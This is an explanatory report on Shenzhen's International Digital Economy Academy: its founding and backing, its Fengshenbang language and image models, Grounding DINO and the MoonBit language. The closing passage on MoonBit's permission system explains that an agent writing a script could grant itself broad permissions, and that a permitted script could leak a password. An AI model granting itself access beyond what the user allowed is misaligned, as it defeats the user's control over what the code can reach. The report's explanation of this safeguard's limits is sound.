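# The International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA) in Shenzhen and its Fengshenbang models

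## How IDEA was founded and who backs it, 2020 to 2022

The International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA, in Chinese 粤港澳大湾区数字经济研究院) is a research institute in Shenzhen's Futian District that works on artificial intelligence (AI) and its use in industry. Harry Shum, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, founded the institute in 2020 and chairs its council. Software developers know IDEA for Fengshenbang, a family of open Chinese models launched in November 2021, and for programs that detect objects in images. The Chinese name places the institute in the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, the official term for Hong Kong, Macao and nine neighbouring mainland cities, including Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

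### Harry Shum

Shum, whose name in Mandarin is Shen Xiangyang, received a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University in 1996 and joined Microsoft Research in the United States that year. In 1998 he moved to Beijing as a founding member of the company's Chinese laboratory, which Microsoft later renamed Microsoft Research Asia. He stayed nine years and rose from researcher to managing director. According to *Harry Shum*, a University of Hong Kong profile, he oversaw the laboratory's work with universities across the Asia-Pacific region and ran an applied research centre for search and advertising. He then moved into engineering management at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

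According to South China University of Technology's *SHEN Xiangyang*, Shum was an executive vice president of Microsoft from 2013 to 2019, in charge of Microsoft Research and the AI product division. He also worked on AI ethics there. His research is in computer vision and computer graphics, and he was elected to the national engineering academies of the United States in 2017 and the United Kingdom in 2018.

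Shum's career partly explains why IDEA has tried both to do research and to put it to use. In Beijing, he had helped build a Chinese research laboratory from scratch, with university partners, and South China University of Technology credits him with training a generation of Chinese computer scientists. At Bing, and later as head of Microsoft's AI products, he was responsible for getting research into use.

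### Founding, legal form and governance

Official sources give 2020 as IDEA's founding year but don't specify a month. The year appears in 河套网's *International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA)* (2021), a profile on the website of the Shenzhen-Hong Kong cooperation zone where the institute has its offices, and in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's (HKUST) announcement of a partnership with IDEA. Only LabIndex's *IDEA Lab*, an entry in an online index of AI laboratories, dates the founding to November 2020, and it cites no source. That month is plausible but unconfirmed. IDEA advertised its first conference for November 2021 and promised to show the results of the past year, which fits a start in late 2020.

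IDEA's legal form is less certain. LabIndex classes it as a nonprofit, but there is better evidence in *企业年金受托管理服务项目招标公告* (2024), a tender notice in which the institute sought a trustee for its staff pension scheme. The agent running the tender followed national and Shenzhen procurement rules and stated that a supervising department had approved the project. An ordinary private company would not normally need that approval to choose a pension manager. However, the scheme is an enterprise annuity, the type of supplementary pension that Chinese companies offer. Government bodies and standard public institutions use occupational annuities instead, and Futian District's science and industry bureau (深圳市福田区科技和工业信息化局) budgets for one for its own employees. These details suggest that IDEA is under government supervision but employs people on terms closer to a company's. They do not prove how it is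 registered, and the 2024 arrangement may be newer than the institute.

A president runs IDEA under a council chaired by Shum. HTCZ (2023), a later profile from the same cooperation zone, describes the same structure. Guo Jian was executive president by July 2022, according to *“IDEA Class”, a joint doctoral training program* (2022), an announcement by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). Neither of the zone's profiles names the other council members or explains who appoints them. The council's membership matters for judging IDEA's independence, because a district government with seats on it would have a direct say in choosing the president and setting the programme.

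IDEA occupies the 39th and 57th floors of the Shenzhen-Hong Kong Collaborative Innovation Center, a tower in the cooperation zone on the border with Hong Kong. The authorities have set the zone aside for research and technology that draw on both sides. IDEA also has its own building, the IDEA Center, at 1 Hongliu Avenue in the Futian Bonded Zone. HTCZ's *IDEA Center* (2023) describes the team there as academicians, well-known professors and specialists from leading technology companies.

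The number of staff is unclear. None of the zone's profiles from 2021 to 2023 includes it, and the 2024 tender put the pension scheme's annual assets at about 8.83 million yuan without giving the number of members.

### District and city backing

The evidence of public backing is strongest for Futian District. IDEA's *Host Organizations* lists the People's Government of Futian District as host of the first IDEA Conference, the district's Science and Technology Innovation Bureau as organizer, and IDEA as co-organizer. The conference is the institute's main public event, and the first one took place within about a year of the founding.

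The conference took place in Futian on 22 and 23 November 2021. IDEA (2021) credited Shum with initiating it and described it as the institute's annual meeting on science and technology. The programme was to include more than ten forums, over 40 industry leaders and the first results of five research centres. The organisers wanted researchers and entrepreneurs to meet, and hoped the event would eventually contribute to a "trillion-level" digital economy in Shenzhen and the Greater Bay Area.

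Smaller signs also point to the district. The institute's tender gives its full Chinese name with "Futian" in brackets at the end. Ouyang Huiyu, a deputy mayor of the district, witnessed IDEA's first agreement with the Guangzhou university in June 2021.

LabIndex, by contrast, names the Shenzhen municipal government as IDEA's backer. The first clear instance of city bodies appearing beside the institute is from 2022. For that year's conference, IDEA's *Host Organizations* lists three "guiding units": the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Commission (深圳市科技创新委员会), the Shenzhen Human Resources Bureau and the Futian District government. IDEA had moved up to the role of sponsor. At Chinese events, a guiding unit lends its authority but does not necessarily provide funding. The commission draws up and runs the city's own science funding plans, so a city research grant to IDEA would probably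 pass through it. The listing is good evidence that the city endorsed the conference, but not that it gave IDEA a grant.

No public figure was found for what either government has paid. The cooperation zone's profiles and IDEA's conference announcements give no amounts. The Futian science and industry bureau planned to spend about 415 million yuan in 2025, 389 million of it on projects, and no budget line names IDEA. This proves little about 2020 to 2022, because the budget is from several years later, another department could be paying, and some of the bureau's headings, such as 150 million yuan for industrial development and 27 million for talent policy, are broad enough to include a grant to a research institute.

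### What officials expect in return

IDEA was one of several institutes that Shenzhen's governments backed at about this time. In late September 2020, Futian District agreed with Tsinghua University in Beijing to set up an institute of economics and management. Shenzhen Daily's *Tsinghua to build SZ economic institute* (2020) reported that it would be an independent legal entity with a temporary campus in Futian, offer postgraduate degrees and attract talented people to the district. *A New Chapter* (2020), by Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management, also lists entrepreneurship education, recruitment and think-tank work among the institute's functions.

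Other governments in the city made similar arrangements. In October 2020 Bao'an District signed a supplementary agreement with a local university, SUSTech, that placed a new institute of industrial technology in a building in the district (Yang, 2020, *Signing Ceremony of Southern Institute of Industrial Technology (Shenzhen) held*). The city government and the State Information Center, a national body, together founded a big data institute in IDEA's cooperation zone, according to 河套网's *Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau Greater Bay Area Big Data Research Institute* (2021). The exchange is much the same in each case. A government offers a location, official standing and usually money, and the partner brings scientists and a reputation that the government could not build quickly by itself.

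Officials then check what the public money has achieved, often against numerical targets. In 2021, Longgang District Government said it set performance targets for science projects beforehand, supervised the work while it ran, and evaluated it afterwards. Futian's science and industry bureau applies a similar procedure to all its project spending, with a monitoring report by the end of August and a self-evaluation when the year or the project ends. For its industrial development fund in 2025, the bureau aimed to handle applications from 100 companies, add about five research platforms of city rank or higher, hold two innovation events, and pay out a quarter of the money each quarter.

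There is no record of whether Futian has set IDEA targets of this kind. The cooperation zone, HTCZ, has published more general hopes. It expects the institute to train world-class teams, make breakthroughs that industry can use, and become a major technology platform for the Greater Bay Area's digital economy, mainly in AI and financial technology. An institute with such sponsors has good reason to release software that many people use, hold large public events and look for commercial partners, and less reason to spend a decade on theory. This is an inference from the sponsors' stated aims, but it fits what IDEA later did.

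### The partnership with HKUST(GZ)

Research institutes do not normally award degrees, so IDEA needed a university partner to train doctoral students. On 1 June 2021 it signed a framework agreement with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), or HKUST(GZ), a new mainland sister of the university in Hong Kong. HKUST(GZ) was still being set up and did not yet have final approval from the Ministry of Education. Shum and the university's president, Lionel Ni, signed the agreement by video link between Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. It covered recruitment, student training, joint projects and shared research equipment. Ni called IDEA one of the university's first strategic partners.

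After the ministry approved the university, Ni and Shum signed an agreement on 4 July 2022 at HKUST(GZ) in Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, to train PhD students jointly in an "IDEA Class". HKUST(GZ) described it as the university's first joint doctoral programme and planned to admit the first students in autumn 2023. Research would focus on AI in finance, robotics and automation, and computer vision. The university would provide teachers and equipment, and IDEA would contribute its approach to combining research with training. The announcement did not give the number of places or the budget.

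The tie became personal as well as institutional in March 2023, when HKUST in Hong Kong appointed Shum chairman of its council.

### Basic terms

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text, called a token, is likely to come next in a passage or fill a gap within it. In English a token is a word or part of a word, and in Chinese it is often a single character. A model that predicts the next token can write by adding one token after another, while a model that fills gaps is more useful for sorting and analysing existing text.

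Parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine its estimates. At the start of training they are more or less random. The model predicts a token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. After very many such steps, the predictions become good. Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, and a larger model generally needs more computing power to train and run.

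Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns in this way from a large body of general text or images. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples for a particular use, such as answering medical questions. Few organisations can afford to pre-train a large model, but many can afford to fine-tune one if its developer releases it with open weights. This means publishing the trained parameters, so that anyone can download the model, run it and usually fine-tune it. The data and software used for training may remain private.

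Zero-shot and few-shot tests are two ways to test a model. Suppose the task is to sort news headlines by subject. In a zero-shot test, the model gets the headlines and the list of subjects but no solved examples. In a few-shot test, it first gets a handful of headlines with the right answers. Testers either briefly fine-tune the model on these examples or include them in the text it reads before answering. Zero-shot and few-shot scores are not directly comparable, and few-shot scores are not directly comparable with each other if they are based on different numbers of examples.

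## The Fengshenbang models, 2021 to 2024

Shum announced Fengshenbang at the first IDEA Conference on 22 November 2021. IDEA's research centre for Cognitive Computing and Natural Language (CCNL), under Jiaxing Zhang, ran the project. Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Fengshenbang 1.0* that the English-language community dominated pre-trained models, although Chinese has more native speakers than any other language, and that many users lacked the computing power to train a large model. To address this, CCNL planned a shared collection of Chinese models. Anyone who needed a new model would take the closest existing one, train it a little further and release the result, so that nobody had to repeat the same pre-training. The project's own introduction describes this plan, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy.

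### Parts, licence and names

Fengshenbang consisted of the models, a software framework called Fengshen for training and fine-tuning them, and a benchmark, which is a set of tests with a public ranking. IDEA-CCNL chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the material, even for profit, as long as they keep the copyright notices. It published the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and then released the framework on 30 June 2022. The framework combined existing tools such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which spread the training of one model over many processors.

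A model's name has up to four parts: the series, the design, the number of parameters and any extra training. In Erlangshen-Roberta-110M-NLI, Erlangshen is the series for understanding text. Like the other series, it is named after a god in a Chinese novel. Roberta is the design, Facebook's refinement of Google's BERT, a language model that fills in gaps in text. The model has 110 million parameters. CCNL fine-tuned it for natural language inference (NLI), the task of determining whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Someone with that task could use the model without training it further.

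The main series were:

| Series | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Erlangshen | Understanding text, such as sorting news or recognising a bad review | 90 million to 3.9 billion |
| Wenzhong | Writing text | 100 million to 3.5 billion |
| Randeng | Turning one text into another, as in translation and summarising | 70 million to 5 billion |
| Taiyi | Combining text with images and other media | 80 million to 1 billion |
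| Yuyuan | Specialist fields, mainly medicine | 100 million to 3.5 billion |

By September 2022 the catalogue had 49 models. Few had new designs, because CCNL usually took a design that others had published for English and pre-trained it on WuDao, a very large collection of Chinese text. CCNL trained the Yuyuan medical models on PubMed, a mostly English database of biomedical papers, so they did little for the shortage of Chinese models.

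### Erlangshen-MegatronBert-1.3B

The project first became known for Erlangshen-MegatronBert-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters. As far as CCNL knew, it was the largest open Chinese BERT at its release. IDEA-CCNL trained it for 14 days on 32 of Nvidia's A100 processors, using 180 GB of WuDao. (The project's introduction gives 280 GB, but the 2022 paper also has the lower figure.)

BERT learns by predicting hidden tokens. CCNL changed this training in four ways, the first of which was to hide whole words. Chinese has no spaces between words, and many words have two or more characters. For example, 今天心情不好 ("I'm in a bad mood today") consists of 今天 (today), 心情 (mood) and 不好 (not good). Standard BERT training hides single characters, so the model might be given 今天心□不好. It can predict the missing character from 心 alone, because 心情 is a common word, so it learns little about the sentence. Whole-word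 masking hides both characters, leaving 今天□□不好. The model then has to use the context, and even that may not be enough, since "weather" or "health" would fit as well as "mood".

CCNL also hid informative words more often than others, whereas BERT's developers hid words at random. Zhang and colleagues left the details of how the software found the informative words to a later paper. The third change was sentence-order prediction. The original BERT was trained to predict whether two passages belonged together, which it could often do from their topics. Erlangshen was instead trained to predict whether two consecutive passages were in the right order, a task where the topic doesn't help.

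The last change kept training stable. A model like BERT passes numbers through a stack of layers, and a step called normalisation rescales them to a workable range. BERT normalises after each layer. When CCNL did the same in larger models, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose abnormally fast. CCNL solved this by normalising before each layer instead.

After fine-tuning, Erlangshen beat RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, a Chinese model about a quarter of its size, on six of seven tasks, mostly by around one percentage point. Its largest lead was in working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 92.4% against 89.1%. IDEA-CCNL's *Erlangshen MegatronBert 3.9B Chinese* reports that a version three times the size scored 82.8% on one inference test, up from 79.2%, but slightly lower than the smaller model on two other tasks.

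### The CLUE rankings and "above human"

Erlangshen did better in public rankings. On 10 November 2021, twelve days before the launch, it took first place on FewCLUE, the few-shot part of the Chinese benchmark CLUE. It led ZeroCLUE, the zero-shot part, on 24 January 2022, and CLUE's semantic matching task on 10 July. CCNL also announced that the model had beaten the human score on two FewCLUE tasks, news classification and idioms.

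In the news task from *FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a model sorts headlines from the news app TouTiao into 15 categories after seeing 16 examples of each. In the idiom task, it sees 42 examples and picks which of seven idioms fits a gap. Beating people at these tasks after so few examples is a real achievement. But headlines are marked against TouTiao's own categories, so a person who reasonably files a story about a games company under technology may be marked wrong. Xu and colleagues also removed some of the easy headlines. People scored only 82.40% across all nine tasks, so a model could beat them and still make many mistakes. A model trained on 180 GB of Chinese text has probably also seen far more idioms than most readers have. CCNL claimed no lead over people on the other seven tasks.

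Similar doubts arose when models from Tencent and Alibaba passed the human score on the main CLUE ranking, apparently in 2022. Tencent's model scored 86.918, compared with 86.678 for humans. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent and Alibaba’s AI models understand Chinese better than humans* also cited earlier research from Auburn University and Adobe, which had found that many models with better-than-human scores could not detect when the words of a sentence had been shuffled.

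Developers used Erlangshen, which had about 4,500 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in August 2022. That is a respectable number for a specialised Chinese model, though one person may account for many downloads.

### UniMC: every task as multiple choice

To sort texts, a BERT-type model normally needs an extra output layer that the developer has to train on labelled examples, which was a drawback for CCNL's users. CCNL and researchers at Waseda and Tsinghua universities proposed a way to avoid this in *Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* (2022). Their model, UniMC, treats every task as a multiple-choice question.

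For example, to judge a film review that reads "It's a cookie-cutter movie, a cut-and-paste job", the software gives UniMC the review and two options, "it's great" and "it's terrible", with a hidden token in front of each. The model predicts whether each hidden token is "yes" or "no", and the software picks the option with the strongest "yes". BERT-type models already learn to predict hidden tokens in pre-training, and a new task needs only new options. The software also stops the options from influencing each other while the model processes the text, which raised average accuracy from 39.1%, hardly above guessing, to 78.6%.

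UniMC first needed training on other multiple-choice tasks. Without it, the model averaged 38.4%, the same as random guessing. With it, a version with 235 million parameters outscored some models hundreds or thousands of times larger. On the first round of ANLI, an English inference test with deliberately difficult questions, it scored 52.0%, against 48.4% for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. On sorting encyclopedia entries into 13 topics, it scored 88.9%, against 59.7% for GPT-3. The comparison with Google's FLAN, which has 137 billion parameters, was closer, with UniMC scoring higher on 12 of 17 datasets. The team claimed an advantage on two pronoun tests, Winogrande and WSC, but FLAN scored higher on both in the team's own results.

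A bigger problem is that the team ran many of the tests twice, with and without a question such as "What is topic of the articles?" in front of the text, and consistently used the better score in the main results. With the question, the encyclopedia score falls from 88.9% to 60.1%, about level with GPT-3, and the ANLI score falls to 47.5%, below PaLM. The researchers suggest that the question helps with spoken language and is unnecessary for written text. But they worked this out after seeing the scores, and someone with no labelled examples could not have checked which version to use. UniMC still needed remarkably little computing power for its accuracy, although its lead over much larger models was less secure than it looked. It could also only choose from given answers, not generate text.

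A Chinese version topped both FewCLUE and ZeroCLUE on 30 August 2022.

### The missing benchmark

Fengshenbang's own benchmark hardly got started. At the launch, CCNL expected to announce it within months. In September 2022 Zhang and colleagues described a Chinese translation of SuperGLUE, a set of English tests, as "coming soon". By then they had produced one question-answering task that required specialist knowledge, for a 2022 contest at NLPCC, a Chinese conference on language processing. There is no sign of the full ranking. In June 2026 IDEA-CCNL's Hugging Face page still had the launch text, with the benchmark due "in the next few months".

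### Ziya: extending LLaMA to Chinese

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a catalogue of separate models for sorting, summarising and translating soon looked dated, because one chat model could do all three. CCNL built its chat model from LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers in early 2023, instead of pre-training one from scratch. It uploaded the model, Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1, on 17 May 2023.

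LLaMA had been trained on little Chinese text, and its vocabulary had so few Chinese characters that most took several tokens each. This made Chinese text slow to process, and less of it fit in the model's input. CCNL added more than 7,000 common characters, bringing the vocabulary to 39,410 tokens, and continued pre-training on 110 billion tokens of Chinese and English. According to Hugging Face's *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1*, this took 160 A100 processors eight days, nearly three times the processor time that Erlangshen had needed. The team reported machine crashes and sudden jumps in the loss along the way. It then fine-tuned the model on about five million examples, ordered from easy to hard, and trained it on human feedback.

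Fengshenbang's *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-Pretrain-v1* compares the model, before fine-tuning, with LLaMA. In zero-shot tests on Chinese school subjects, scores rose from 29.6% to 44.3% in geography and from 33.8% to 41.9% in history, but only from 28.8% to 30.6% in mathematics. The extra training on Chinese did not ruin the model's English. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 42.4% to 43.3%, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 32.6% to 24.9%.

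Because CCNL built on LLaMA, it had to accept Meta's terms, which prohibited commercial use and did not let CCNL publish the complete weights. CCNL therefore released only the differences between its weights and Meta's, and users had to get LLaMA separately and run a script to add the two together. IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1* (2023) was labelled GPL-3.0, which normally allows commercial use, but the accompanying text forbade it. These restrictions were a step backwards for a project that had begun under Apache 2.0 and invited companies to join.

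### Ziya2 and the case for better data

Meta allowed commercial use of its next model, LLaMA2. In *Ziya2: Data-centric Learning is All LLMs Need*, Gan, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained its 13-billion-parameter version on about 700 billion more tokens, over six times as many as for the first Ziya. Much of the work went into cleaning text. The team used small models trained on Wikipedia to score each document by how predictable its language was, and threw away the worst 40%. They used more than 30 rules to remove abusive or badly formatted text, and further software to remove duplicates. People then checked 1,000 samples. If too many failed, the team tightened the filters and started again.

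The training had three stages. Ziya2 first read 650 billion tokens of general Chinese, English and computer code. It then worked through tasks with answers, mixed with an equal amount of the earlier text so that it would not lose its English. Finally it trained on a small set of rewritten mathematics problems. The results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Ziya-13B | LLaMA2-13B | Baichuan2-13B | Ziya2-13B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
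|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, English) | 43.9 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 68.5 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, Chinese) | 31.1 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 54.1 |
| C-Eval (exam questions, Chinese) | 29.0 | 35.0 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.0 | 28.8 | 52.8 | 68.5 | 57.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 3.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 28.9 | 52.4 |

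The first Ziya, built on Meta's original LLaMA, scored below plain LLaMA2 on all six tests, including the two in Chinese. Meta's new release had overtaken months of IDEA's work. Ziya2 was far stronger. It roughly matched Baichuan2, a model from a Chinese start-up, on general knowledge and beat it on school mathematics and programming.

The jump on GSM8K calls for some caution because much of it came in the third stage, from problems that closely resembled the test. Gan and colleagues warned that the model might merely have learned the format. Its score on competition mathematics rose by only six points.

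They also tried to measure which qualities of data matter. Their fitted formula for the loss L is:

L = D^(−0.06) + 0.31, where D = (1.66 × coherence + 1.98 × readability + 0.70 × similarity) × V + 1.24 × 10^10

V is the amount of new training data, and similarity is how closely the data resemble the test. A larger D means a lower loss, so the weights suggest that coherent, readable text helps more than text resembling the test. The evidence for this is thin, because although the team fitted the formula to 84 measurements, these came from only three datasets, one per training stage. Coherence and readability therefore took only three values each, too few to separate their effects with confidence.

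### Taiyi and Chinese prompts for images

Chinese users of image generators had the same language problem. Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A second model, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide each step. Stable Diffusion's encoder worked mainly for English. Users could translate their prompts, but that works badly for poetry. One of CCNL's demonstration prompts was 飞流直下三千尺，油画, a line by the Tang poet Li Bai about a waterfall plunging three thousand feet, followed by "oil painting".

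On 1 November 2022 CCNL released what it called the first Chinese Stable Diffusion. The usual method at the time was to replace the English text encoder with a Chinese one and keep the image generator. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Taiyi-Diffusion-XL* that such a model loses its ability to understand English. Their later version kept the original encoder and added the most common Chinese characters to its vocabulary, much as Ziya had done with LLaMA. They also had another model write detailed captions for the training images, because captions from the web are often wrong or irrelevant.

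Taiyi-Diffusion-XL scored better than other open models in both languages, though its lead in Chinese was small. It scored 0.225 on a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt, against 0.220 for its closest competitor, Alt-Diffusion, and 0.197 for the first Taiyi. For human evaluation, the team discussed sample pictures but gave no ratings. It conceded that commercial generators might still be better, mainly because it had used only "copyright-compliant" images. That claim is hard to reconcile with its use of LAION, a collection of images from across the web, to train the text encoder.

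### The end of releases

Taiyi-Diffusion-XL, from January 2024, is the last major Fengshenbang release with a paper. The project's news list ends on 5 June 2023 and doesn't mention Ziya2. The last recorded change to the code repository is from 13 August 2024, but Ecosyste.ms last checked it in April 2025, so a later change is possible. By then the repository had 4,106 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and 104 open issues. Gan and colleagues had planned a chat version of Ziya2 and models with 70 billion parameters, but the project's introduction lists neither.

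Before joining IDEA, Zhang worked at Microsoft Research Asia and Ant Financial and was chief scientist of 360 Financial. It is unclear what happened to CCNL. In March 2025 HKUST(GZ)'s page *ZHANG Jiaxing 张家兴* still listed him as an adjunct associate professor and the head of IDEA's cognitive computing centre. University pages are often out of date, so this is weak evidence that the centre was still active.

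Money is the most likely reason for the decline, though IDEA has not confirmed this. Baichuan had already trained its 13-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens in 2023, nearly four times what CCNL added to LLaMA2's training, and larger companies could spend much more. Their open models also made it unnecessary to adapt an American model for Chinese. Ziya2 still has a small place in research on training data, and a survey of the field, *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), cites it. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models in any language were Chinese and could carry out long software projects as agents, whereas Ziya2 had solved 29% of the short programming exercises in HumanEval.

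## Vision, software, drones and drug discovery, 2022 to 2026

Fengshenbang had to compete with companies that could spend far more on training. IDEA's vision researchers worked on a narrower problem, finding objects in pictures, which needed much less computing power. They trained the smaller version of their best-known model, Grounding DINO, on 16 Nvidia V100 processors, while the first Ziya used 160 A100s, a newer type. IDEA's *Conference Agenda* for 2022 lists the group's leader, Lei Zhang, as chair scientist of the institute's computer vision and robotics centre.

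### Grounding DINO: finding objects by name

A standard object detector finds only the categories on a fixed list. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that looks for whatever name or short description the user types. It adds language to DINO, a detector with a fixed list. Five of the twelve authors, including Liu, were interns at IDEA from universities such as Tsinghua and HKUST.

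Suppose a user gives the model a photo of a cat on a table and types "cat. table." One network turns the photo into more than 10,000 lists of numbers, called features, each describing a small region. BERT turns the text into at most 256 features. Six layers then mix the two sets, so that the features of a furry region take in information from the word "cat", and vice versa.

Next, the model chooses where to look. It scores each image region by its best match with any part of the text:

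score of region i = the largest value of (xᵢ · tⱼ) over all text features tⱼ

Here xᵢ is the region's feature, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The model keeps the 900 regions with the highest scores, which should include the cat and the table but little of the wall behind them. These regions become "queries", or candidate objects. Further layers adjust a box around each one, using both the image and the text again. The model then compares each candidate with the words and returns one box labelled "cat" and another labelled "table". The software also stops the category names from influencing each other, much as CCNL did with the answer options in UniMC.

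Grounding DINO scored 52.5 average precision (AP) on COCO, a standard test with 80 common categories, without training on any COCO images. AP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, with tighter boxes and fewer false alarms. An earlier open detector, GLIP, scored 49.8. With training on COCO, Grounding DINO reached 62.6.

The zero-shot score is good, but it doesn't prove much about unfamiliar objects, because the training data included Objects365, a large labelled collection whose categories overlap with COCO's. When Liu and colleagues trained a small version of plain DINO on Objects365 and matched its categories to COCO's, it scored 46.2 on COCO without using language. Grounding DINO scored 46.7 with the same data and network size. ODinW, which draws on more varied collections of images, is a better test of free text. Grounding DINO set a record on it,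 but averaged only 26.1.

### Grounded SAM and DINO-X

A box is too crude for many uses, such as removing a person from a photo. *Segment Anything* (SAM), a model from Meta, can trace an object's exact outline, but it normally needs a point or a box to show which object to trace. *Grounded SAM* (2024) describes how IDEA and outside contributors combined SAM with Grounding DINO without further training. Grounding DINO turns the user's text into boxes, and SAM turns the boxes into outlines.

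The combination averaged 48.7 AP across 25 small collections of images, against 42.1 for UNINEXT, a single model for several tasks. Scores varied widely, from 84.5 on chickens to 11.9 on brain tumours and 8.4 on parts of houses. Developers can add a model that lists what is in a picture, so that the software labels whole images automatically and saves people much of the work of preparing training data. They can also add Stable Diffusion to replace the selected object.

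In November 2024 IDEA combined more of these functions in one model. According to *DINO-X* (2024), users can point to an example in the picture instead of describing the object, or ask the model to find every object without naming any. The model can also trace outlines, write captions and mark the joints of people and hands. IDEA trained it on over 100 million images. It scored 56.0 on COCO and 63.3 on the rare categories of LVIS, a test with a much longer list of objects. IDEA's previous best model scored 57.5 on those rare categories. The new model's outlines were still clearly worse than Grounded SAM's, though it produced them with less computation.

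IDEA had published weights for Grounding DINO, but for DINO-X it announced an API, a service to which users send their images. There is little good evidence of how many people use any of these models. LabIndex ranks them among the most widely adopted open detectors and credits Grounding DINO with tens of thousands of GitHub stars, but it cites no source, and stars don't measure use.

### Visincept and GeoTwin

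By 2026 Zhang was also being identified with a company, Visincept (视启未来). *欢迎黄仁勋归来！沈向洋近3小时硬核演讲，灵巧手是人类在AI面前最后的尊严* (2026), a report by the technology outlet 智东西 on the IDEA Conference of 24 November, calls him "Zhang Lei of Visincept" and credits his team with GeoTwin, a system that turns first-person video into training data for robots. The company therefore looks like a spin-off from IDEA's vision centre, but it is unconfirmed whether IDEA owns part of it or has rights to GeoTwin.

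Robots have far less training data than language models. Shum told the conference that the amount available had not even reached what was used for GPT-2, released in 2019. With GeoTwin, a person wears a camera and does a job with bare hands. The software works out the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand, even when an object hides some of them. It also has to subtract the wearer's head movement, so that a still hand doesn't seem to move, and keep the fingertip paths smooth enough for a robot to follow. It then labels the actions.

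DINO-X already marked 21 points on a hand, so the new work is mainly in depth and movement. The team demonstrated a robot giving a manicure, which takes many steps in a very small space. 智东西 did not report the robot's success rate or GeoTwin's accuracy.

### MoonBit

IDEA started work on the programming language MoonBit in October 2022. Zhang Hongbo of IDEA's basic software centre leads the project. He compares MoonBit to general-purpose languages such as Go and Java in *Introducing MoonBit and a few reflections from building the ReScript toolchain*, a post on the forum of ReScript, an older language he helped build.

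The MoonBit team launched its programming language in August 2023 with a focus on efficiency and simplicity, and in the first year aimed it at cloud services and small devices. IDEA now presents it as a language for AI agents. In its MoonBit roadmap, the team promised version 1.0 for the first half of 2026, but in June it moved the target to the third quarter (MoonBit, 2026). IDEA presented version 1.0 at the November conference. A 1.0 release normally means that developers' code will keep working, but less than three weeks before the conference the team was still removing old features and warning of another incompatible change.

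#### The comparison with Rust

MoonBit's main rival for this use is Rust, a language whose compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many kinds of mistake. IDEA's team asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write a database engine in each language and repeated the experiment three times. The team ran 500 tests on the programs, with over 200 hidden from the model so that it could not write code just to pass them. Pass rates were similar, but the MoonBit versions took 12% fewer tokens, making them somewhat cheaper to produce.

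Parity with Rust is a good result for such a new language, because models have seen far more Rust in training. The 12% figure is less reliable, because IDEA ran the test itself on only one kind of program, and three runs are too few to rule out chance when 智东西 gives no figures for how much they varied.

In another of IDEA's tests, MoonBit compiled several hundred packages in about a tenth of the time Rust took. Compilation speed matters for agents, which may recompile a program after every change. The team had claimed ten to a hundred times Rust's speed in its earlier announcement of MoonBit 0.8.0, so this result is at the bottom of that range.

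*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) provides some outside evidence, having tested models on MoonBit and Gleam, another new language. Before March 2024, GitHub had only 7 MoonBit repositories and 560 for Gleam, so most models had been trained on very little of either. An enthusiastic article about MoonBit, 新浪网's *AI 时代的编程语言，这次是来自中国的底层创新* (2026), reports that a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder with extra training in each language solved 25.9% of the harder problems in MoonBit and 12.5% in Gleam. A further step to restore the model's ability to follow instructions raised the scores to 32.6% and 26.1%. This narrowed the gap from 13 points to under 7, so the gap does not depend on the languages alone. Adding solved examples or retrieved reference material to the prompt also helped models more in MoonBit than in Gleam, which the researchers partly credited to MoonBit's design.

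The number of MoonBit packages grew from about 2,500 to 36,000 during 2026, and IDEA counted almost 3 million downloads in the month before the conference. Agents can also write and download packages, so these figures do not show how many people use MoonBit.

#### Checking code that an AI wrote

MoonBit has two protections for people who run code they have not read. One limits what a program can access. The release notes of 5 November give an example (MoonBit, 2026). A short script that begins with an empty list of permissions tries to read a file called data.json, then tries to start another program to read it. MoonBit blocks both attempts. A second script lists the file and the helper program among its permissions, and it works.

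The permissions are easy to inspect, but someone has to do it, because an agent that writes the whole script could also grant itself broad permissions unless the user sets limits outside the script. 新浪网 acknowledges that the protection is much weaker than an operating system's isolation of programs. For example, a script with permission to contact a website and use a password can send the password to that site.

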